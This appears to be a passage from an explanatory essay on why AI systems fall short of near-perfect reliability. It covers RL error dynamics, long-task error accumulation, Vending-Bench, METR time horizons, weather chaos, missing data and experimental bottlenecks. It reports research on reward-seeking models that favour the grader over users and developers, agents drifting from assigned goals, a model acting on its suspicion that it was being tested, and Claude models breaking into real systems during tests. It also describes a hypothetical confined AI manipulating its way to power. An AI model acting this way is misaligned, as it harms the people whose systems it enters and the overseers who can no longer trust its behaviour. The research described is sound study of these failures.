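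But the training method may still affect random and consistent errors differently. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. If it solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, training can strengthen what it did in those three, but if it fails the same way every time, it has no successful attempt to learn from. This training should therefore remove random errors more easily than consistent ones, at least on the tasks it covers. As a model improves, it will also begin to solve some harder problems occasionally, so its results on those will be inconsistent at first. Both effects fit the Qwen3 results, in which errors became more consistent with size on easy questions but not on the hardest.

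Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments over skills that work on only one kind of task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and does that.

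An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. It assumes that a model can approach any task either by reasoning about the reward or by using a skill specific to that task, and that it gets better at whichever approach it practises. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, and the model begins by reasoning about the reward in a tenth of them:

| Kinds of task | Practice for each specific skill | Practice at reward-seeking |
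|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| 1,000 | 9 attempts | 1,000 attempts |

When a model trains on more kinds of task, it practices each specific skill less. It practices reward-seeking as much as before, provided that what it learns about reward-seeking in one task carries over to others. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare, as long as reward-seeking also gives some advantage. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that learning a specific skill never helps a model that reasons about the reward. Reward-seeking also isn't the only general strategy. Arithmetic is useful in many tasks too, as one commenter pointed out, and checking one's work presumably is as well.

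If varied training did produce a reward-seeker, its errors could be very consistent. It would follow the score whenever the score differed from what the developers wanted, and averaging the outputs of many copies would not help because they would all make the same errors. Hägele and colleagues allow for this possibility. They divide bias into failure to pursue the training objective and a mismatch between that objective and what the developers intended. If the objective is poorly chosen, they expect the mismatch to dominate as models become more capable and the other errors disappear. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they believe the mismatch contributed little to their results.

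The evidence that training has this effect is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reward-seeking may depend on the model or on the details of its training, though a single attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the original result.

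## Long tasks and the accumulation of errors

A longer task gives a system more chances to make an error, whether its errors are consistent or random. An agent that runs a business or writes a large program may take hundreds of steps towards a single goal, so even a small failure rate at each step can make overall failure likely.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, however the earlier steps went, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the horizon *H*, the number of steps the agent can complete with a chance of success *s*:

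*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely show on a test of single steps, but it adds more than 600 steps to what the agent can do with a 50 per cent chance of success. Sinha and colleagues therefore think that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in 2023 but drew a gloomier conclusion about models that produce text one token at a time, in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

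### Catching mistakes

The formula assumes that an agent never corrects a mistake, which greatly lowers its predicted chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task takes 700 steps and the agent is 99 per cent reliable at each. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is less than one in 1,000. But if it can test its work after every ten steps, and redo them whenever the test fails, it will almost certainly finish. It completes each block correctly about 90 per cent of the time, so it needs an average of 1.11 attempts per block, or about 774 steps in all.

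This is a good argument for near-perfect reasoning, because a machine that tests its work can be far more reliable than any of its individual steps. But the test has to be very good, because if it misses one faulty block in ten, the chance of finishing with no hidden mistake drops to about 48 per cent. Redoing a block, like averaging over attempts, helps only with random errors, and it works only where the agent can undo what it has done.

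### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The model therefore had all the knowledge it needed and never had to decide what to do next.

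The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, without letting them reason before they answered. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15, as the formula predicts for an agent that is only about 95.5 per cent reliable. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

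Reliability also fell as the task went on. One possible reason was that the models used long contexts poorly, and another was that they were reacting to their own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect at that point when the record was entirely correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

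Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, because the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, whereas these models got worse, and making them larger did not help.

Reasoning before each answer kept earlier errors from reducing accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Removing earlier turns from the record also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers only partly helped.

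In another test, models received all the words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped only slightly in an early test, so running many copies may help less with long chains of steps than with single questions.

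An agent with tools would use a spreadsheet to add these numbers without error, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many steps in real work are too vague to hand over to a program. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop online.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tested how well agents could run a simple business for months. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It could search the web, email suppliers, and instruct a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its record, but it could keep as many notes as it liked. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

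The score was the agent's final net worth, counting cash and unsold goods. Each model had five runs, and one person who had never seen the task played once for comparison:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average and worked out that sales rose at weekends, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

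Most collapses began with the same small misunderstanding. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and the second agent reported an error. A person would have looked again later, but the models tended to conclude that something had gone badly wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business although it still had most of its money. It then mistook the continuing $2 fee for theft and tried to report it to the FBI. In one run, o3-mini described its next action for about 1,300 messages instead of calling the tool to perform it.

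These failures don't fit the formula well, because the agents made one mistake about their situation and then took hundreds of steps that followed from it, rather than making hundreds of independent mistakes. The agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It had abandoned its business and been idle for hundreds of messages when it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

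A full memory doesn't explain the collapses either. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across the models there was almost no correlation between when the memory filled up and when sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger memory.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the harder successor, covers a full simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge the agent or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, nearly $2,000 less than for its predecessor, Opus 5.

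The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the old collapses. They still fall far short of the roughly $63,000 that a good strategy could earn, which is about four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The gap comes mostly from the quality of their decisions, such as which supplier to use and how hard to bargain.

### Wrong beliefs and drifting goals

An agent can stay on task for a year and still misread its situation. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest pass rate on the medical records test, ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. The test does include dishonest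 suppliers, so its suspicions were partly right, but they hurt its results.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a more serious misjudgement, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Checking individual steps will not catch this kind of error if each step makes sense given what the agent believes.

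An agent may also stray from its goal. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) on "goal drift" describes agents that had to keep to an assigned goal while their environment offered competing goals, or after they had pursued a different goal as a means to the assigned one. Some of the records were more than 100,000 tokens long. Every agent drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period while others pressed it to change course. The researchers found signs that agents become more likely to continue existing patterns as the record grows, which resembles self-conditioning.

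More recent models resist this pressure well. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managing a simulated hedge fund kept trying to maximise its profits despite it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often kept going in the wrong direction. This is a problem for any system that divides long work between copies of itself, since each copy has to rely on what earlier ones left behind. A fresh copy might help by comparing the results with the original goal without reading the record, though it would know less about why the others acted as they did.

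### The length of tasks that agents can complete

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR uses the time they take to measure difficulty. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. Task length here means the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster.

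*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

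The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

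Doublings of the time horizon also do not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

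### Higher standards of success

A 50 per cent threshold is convenient for measurement because it falls in the middle of the curve, but a system that succeeds half the time is not near-perfect. Horizons at higher thresholds are much shorter. According to METR's report, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and 63 minutes at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

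If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, as the step formula assumes, its 80 per cent horizon would have been 44 minutes. Its actual horizon was shorter because a model fails some tasks regardless of their length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where trying again could have helped.

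METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. We can estimate it roughly by drawing the kind of curve METR fits through GPT-5's 50 and 80 per cent horizons. The curve reaches 99 per cent at tasks of about 30 seconds, some 280 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. The constant-rate formula gives about two minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, but they are far below the 50 per cent horizon of about two hours.

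### Near-perfection or steady improvement

METR expects horizons at higher reliability thresholds to grow at a similar rate, because the 50 and 80 per cent trends are very alike. If it is right and the 50 per cent horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an agent would reach 99 per cent reliability on a task it now completes half the time once the horizon had grown by a factor of 69 to 280. That would take six to just over eight doublings, or 22 to 29 months.

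So the trend supports near-perfect performance on any particular task of this kind fairly soon, but not in general, because at every point there will be longer tasks at which the agent still fails half the time. Under the formula, each doubling of the horizon halves the error rate per step, so the rate approaches zero but never reaches it. Someone who expects superintelligence could reasonably answer that this is enough, since another ten doublings would make the horizon about 1,000 times longer, and few human plans have that many steps.

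That answer assumes that the trend extends to work unlike METR's tasks, most of which a program can score automatically. An agent can also most easily test its own work and backtrack after a mistake on such tasks. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

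Evidence from actual work supports this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 per cent success. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on extrapolating from other benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap, but the extrapolation would have to be off by a factor of more than 30 to explain all of it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI systems start real businesses, the first ventures on display had made between zero and four sales each, and all had lost money. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to judge them.

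Real work also gives an agent fewer chances to correct itself. If a program fails a test, the agent knows within seconds that it has to go back. If the agent chooses the wrong business, the first clear sign may be months of poor sales, which could equally come from bad luck or bad prices. By then it may have taken hundreds of competent steps based on the wrong decision.

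## Weather forecasts and the limits of the available evidence

Some decisions go wrong because the decisive evidence was unavailable. Someone factoring a very large number has all the facts and lacks only computing power, whereas weather forecasters are limited more by missing facts. Their computing power has grown vastly over the past fifty years, but the useful range of their forecasts has grown slowly. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly constant rate. They suspect that forecasters have been using exponentially more computation on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

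### How small errors grow

Weather is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere will eventually develop into completely different weather. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Instruments have limited precision and there are gaps between weather stations, so every forecast starts from a state slightly different from the real one. While the resulting error is small, it doubles at regular intervals:

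error after *t* days = initial error × 2^(*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the doubling time. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes an example from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose work in the 1960s launched the modern study of chaos. If errors double every four days, an error of 1 °C grows to 4 °C in eight days, which is usually tolerable, and to 32 °C in twenty days, which is not. Real errors stop growing once the forecast is no better than a guess.

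Most estimates of the doubling time are shorter than four days. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, gave a range of two to four days for the large models of the time, and *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) gives two to three. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more exact extend the forecast by about twenty days, because errors grow roughly a thousandfold in ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). Another twenty days would require measurements a million times more exact than the originals. A superintelligence with better instruments could forecast further ahead than people can, but each extra week would require about eleven times the precision.

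Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the true position may be worse. Errors in small features, such as a single thunderstorm, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system a thousand kilometres across, and they spread from the small features to the large ones. Imagine that an error takes four days to spread from features 500 km across to features twice that size, and that each smaller step takes half as long as the one above it:

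| Smallest features observed correctly | Time until errors reach features of 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 4 days |
| 250 km | 6 days |
| 125 km | 7 days |
| 62.5 km | 7.5 days |
| About 1 km | 7.99 days |

The steps add up to 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … days, which never reaches eight, however fine the observations. If the atmosphere behaves like this, forecasts have a final limit. Lorenz wrote in his abstract, quoted in Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, that the time available "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". In 1975 he put the limit for day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

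It is less certain whether the real atmosphere has such a limit and, if so, where it lies. The familiar figure of two weeks came from a 1966 report by a committee led by Jule Charney, which relied on errors doubling every five days. Errors doubled in five days in one large model of that period and in ten days in another, and did not grow at all in a third. Lorenz's 1969 model also leaves out several processes that affect how errors grow. When he later changed how the model divided energy between large and small scales, features around 1,000 km across stayed predictable for about four days instead of one. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors already present at large scales may often limit regional forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest scales. More recent simulations, reviewed in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim,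 2025), suggest limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### What learned weather models changed

Traditional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the atmosphere. In recent years researchers have instead trained neural networks on about forty years of reconstructed weather records. A typical network predicts the weather 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks have beaten the best physical models on standard measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

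This success surprised many meteorologists because, by one earlier estimate, forecasting from past records alone would take 10^30 years of data. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that learned models do well partly because their training data leave out small and fast processes. The models learn the average effect of these processes on large weather patterns, but do not reproduce the errors these processes generate.

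Researchers compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. They counted a forecast as useful as long as its pattern of departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real pattern. Forecasts from the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days, and those from the one-hour version for 2.0 days. Tiny errors also grew much faster in the one-hour version, which is closer to how they grow in physical models. That version has to reuse its own output 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain part of the difference in useful range. But the researchers found the same trade-off between realistic error growth and forecast accuracy in a simplified mathematical atmosphere. Networks trained on complete data from it reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of large patterns were about seven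 times less accurate than those of networks trained only on coarse data.

A learned model can therefore forecast well and still understate how quickly uncertainty grows. Chen and colleagues ran four newer models, designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, for five days from one date in June 2021. In all four, errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the fast early growth of the smallest errors. A planner who relied on such a model might be too confident about a sudden storm.

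The advantage of learned models shrinks beyond ten days. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared six learned models with three physical systems at 10 to 15 days, during periods that included extreme heat. The baseline was the historical average for the time of year, which requires no forecast. Only two models, FuXi and ArchesWeather, had a lower average error than this baseline for land temperatures worldwide, by 8.0 and 5.3 per cent. At 15 days FuXi's advantage was 3 per cent and ArchesWeather had none.

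Both models got these scores partly by smoothing their forecasts towards the average, so they badly underestimated the extent of heatwaves. In the regions that had extreme heat, every model beat the historical average, which shows that forecasts made two weeks ahead contain some information. The European physical model identified a larger share of the extreme heat than any learned model did.

### Good forecasts with hindsight

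The most striking evidence against a two-week limit comes from forecasts made using knowledge of the later weather. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, to make its forecasts match what later happened. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted with greater numerical precision, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

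Some starting conditions gave good forecasts for more than two weeks, which should not have happened if small errors always ruined a forecast by then. Vonich and Hakim suggested that errors that grow rapidly at small scales may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. But the adjusted conditions reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62 per cent and that of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 per cent, so the adjustments were partly correcting for GraphCast's own faults.

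A later paper by Vonich and Hakim, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), further weakens their original result. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted the model instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for adjusting the starting conditions. Changing the model worked almost as well, so a good match does not show that the adjusted starting conditions were closer to the real atmosphere. The procedure may have fitted the particular weather that followed, which is easier with the 10.8 million numbers it could adjust. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

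The limit for large weather patterns could therefore be two weeks, three weeks or perhaps longer. A superintelligence might find better starting conditions than today's forecasters do, but it would have to find them without knowing what weather followed.

### Pinball, markets and people

Many systems besides the weather are chaotic. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom is as large as the discs. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

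AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories about superintelligence. In one, a confined AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in power. No intelligence could plan such a chain in detail, because some links would pass through chaotic systems. Markets are probably somewhat chaotic, and they are also hard to predict because traders who notice a pattern act on it and so tend to remove it. Chaos in groups of neurons can make their exact activity unpredictable in less than a second.

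People can be predictable even if their neurons are chaotic. Almost everyone who boards a train to work gets off at the usual station. Heninger and Johnson say it is still unknown whether chaos in neurons grows into differences in behaviour, though they think it likely does for some important aspects. This makes their argument much weaker for manipulation than for weather. A persuader usually needs to predict only which of a few approaches is most likely to work, rather than someone's exact words.

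The statistics of events may be predictable even when single events are not. Lorenz distinguished forecasting the weather on a given day from forecasting whether a whole winter will be colder than usual, which depends partly on slow changes, such as those in ocean temperature. Similarly, a system that can't predict what one customer will buy may still be able to predict a shop's weekly sales. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

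Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that a limit on prediction also matters less if people are nowhere near it. His main evidence is Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events, such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The best volunteers, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Although the superforecasters had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, they also beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

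If some people can use public information to forecast three times as far ahead as others, a machine could plausibly forecast further still. But the tournament's questions mostly concerned the next year or so. In Tetlock's earlier study of long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, concluded that such forecasts are impossible. They argued that nobody could have foreseen the twentieth century, because the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao could have produced girls instead.

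Sotala concludes that the limits are real but still leave plenty of room to forecast better than humans do. This seems right for forecasts a few months or years ahead, and it is compatible with Heninger and Johnson's view. A superintelligence could be by far the best political forecaster in the world and still have little idea who will govern a country in thirty years.

### Patients who never came back

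Evidence about past events can also be missing. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski examine what anyone can conclude when some data are missing.

Suppose doctors treat 1,000 patients and follow up 800, of whom 480 have recovered. The recovery rate for all 1,000 is 48 per cent if none of the other 200 recovered and 68 per cent if all of them did. Every rate in between fits the records equally well, and no amount of reasoning or computation can narrow the range without further assumptions.

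More data of the same kind would not narrow the range either. If the doctors treated a million patients and again lost touch with a fifth of them, the range would still be 20 percentage points wide, because its width equals the share of patients whose results are missing. In recent American election polls, the missing share is commonly above 98 per cent, so we can learn almost nothing about the electorate from them without assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

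Researchers usually assume that the missing patients resemble the others, which gives a recovery rate of 480 out of 800, or 60 per cent. But patients may stay away because they feel well, or because they are too ill to travel. A weaker assumption, such as that between 40 and 70 per cent of the missing patients recovered, is easier to defend but only narrows the overall rate to between 56 and 62 per cent. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger.

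Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning systems will do better than people at finding credible assumptions. They may be too pessimistic, since a system that had read thousands of trials might know a lot about why patients drop out. But that knowledge would be evidence from outside the trial. A better reasoner can use such evidence well, but without it the range stays at 48 to 68 per cent, however well one reasons.

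### Acting without the answer

A reasoner that lacks evidence can look for more. In the medical example, the doctors could trace half of the missing patients through pharmacy records. If 50 of those 100 had recovered, the range would shrink to between 53 and 63 per cent. A capable system should be good at working out which records would help most, but it could settle some questions only by running an experiment.

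A superintelligent system can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that a capable system asked to solve a problem would look for such plans. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but argues that it could still outsmart humanity. This is a convincing answer to anyone who hopes that chaos alone would keep people safe.

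Control is a third option, and it often requires much less foresight than prediction. If a balloon is 1 km off its route and the distance doubles every two days, it will be about 1,000 km off after twenty days. If a pilot steers it back to within 1 km every day, it never strays further than about 1.4 km, and the pilot only has to think one day ahead. AI Impacts makes a similar point about weather, which people can partly influence by seeding clouds, provided they keep adjusting what they do. Good pinball players also try to keep the ball away from the parts of the table where it bounces most.

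To control the balloon, the pilot has to know where it is and have an engine strong enough to move it. A system that could act only once, like the confined AI with its single remark, could not correct the result.

When none of these options settles the matter, the system still has to choose, and there may be no uniquely best way to do it. Suppose the treatment with a recovery rate somewhere between 48 and 68 per cent is new, and the standard treatment is known to cure 55 per cent of patients:

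| Choice | Lowest possible recovery rate | Most it could fall short of the other treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 48% | 7 points |
| Standard treatment | 55% | 13 points |

A doctor who follows the maximin rule chooses the treatment with the best worst-case result, which here is the standard one. A doctor who follows the minimax-regret rule chooses the treatment that could fall short of the alternative by the least, which here is the new one. Dominitz and Manski regard both rules as reasonable. A third doctor might assign probabilities to the possible rates and maximise expected utility, but the records don't determine what those probabilities should be. Two doctors who reason flawlessly could therefore choose different treatments for the same patient.

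Choosing well is also different from getting what one wants. When the mountain pass had a 70 per cent chance of being open, the system delivering medicine was right to take the coast road and its certain 80 doses. If it had known in advance whether the pass would be open, it could have taken the mountain road on the good days and the coast road on the others, and delivered an average of

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 doses

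The difference of 14 doses is due to missing information. Better reasoning can reduce that difference only by learning more from the evidence that the system has or can get in time.

Uncertainty alone does not give people an advantage over a superintelligence, because they usually face it too. They have an advantage when they have information the system lacks. For example, a good forecast may make the mountain road the right choice for the system, but a snowplough driver who has just seen the pass close knows to take another route.

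## AI systems doing research, and the wait for experiments

A system that lacks information can often get it by running an experiment, but then it has to wait for the result. A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than a person still has to wait for cells to divide and patients to recover. AI systems have made the most progress in fields of research that involve no such waiting.

### Mathematics, where checking is quick

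Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct by reasoning alone. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The ranking measures fame rather than difficulty, but many good mathematicians have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem.

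The models still fail at most of what they attempt. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The model therefore failed on nearly ten problems for every one on which it made progress. In mathematics these failures do little harm, because a checker can pick out the successes. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, and another 14 needed repairs.

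Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each success cost around 11 times that, which is still cheap for a result that mathematicians had been unable to reach. But a laboratory with the same success rate would need 333 years to test 4,000 candidate drugs one at a time if each test took a month.

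*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes the same comparison. Programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions have improved on mathematical results that had stood for decades, because scoring each candidate takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

### Ideas that nobody has tested yet

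In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 per cent who said it had shrunk. Some 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

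A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 ideas a year and test all of them. With AI, it thinks of 60 and tests 25. Its backlog grows by 35 ideas a year, although it tests more ideas than before. The extra ideas may also be worse than the old ones. Codreanu said in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the study did not examine the quality of the ideas, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

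Scientists also have to check AI's output. Of those who save time by using AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. In laboratory subjects, checking often means doing the experiment. Hall gives the example of a predicted protein function, which researchers can confirm only by making the protein and testing it in a living system.

Records of actual use show a similar divide. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI should be least able to do, which includes most physical work.

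### Two attempts to automate AI research

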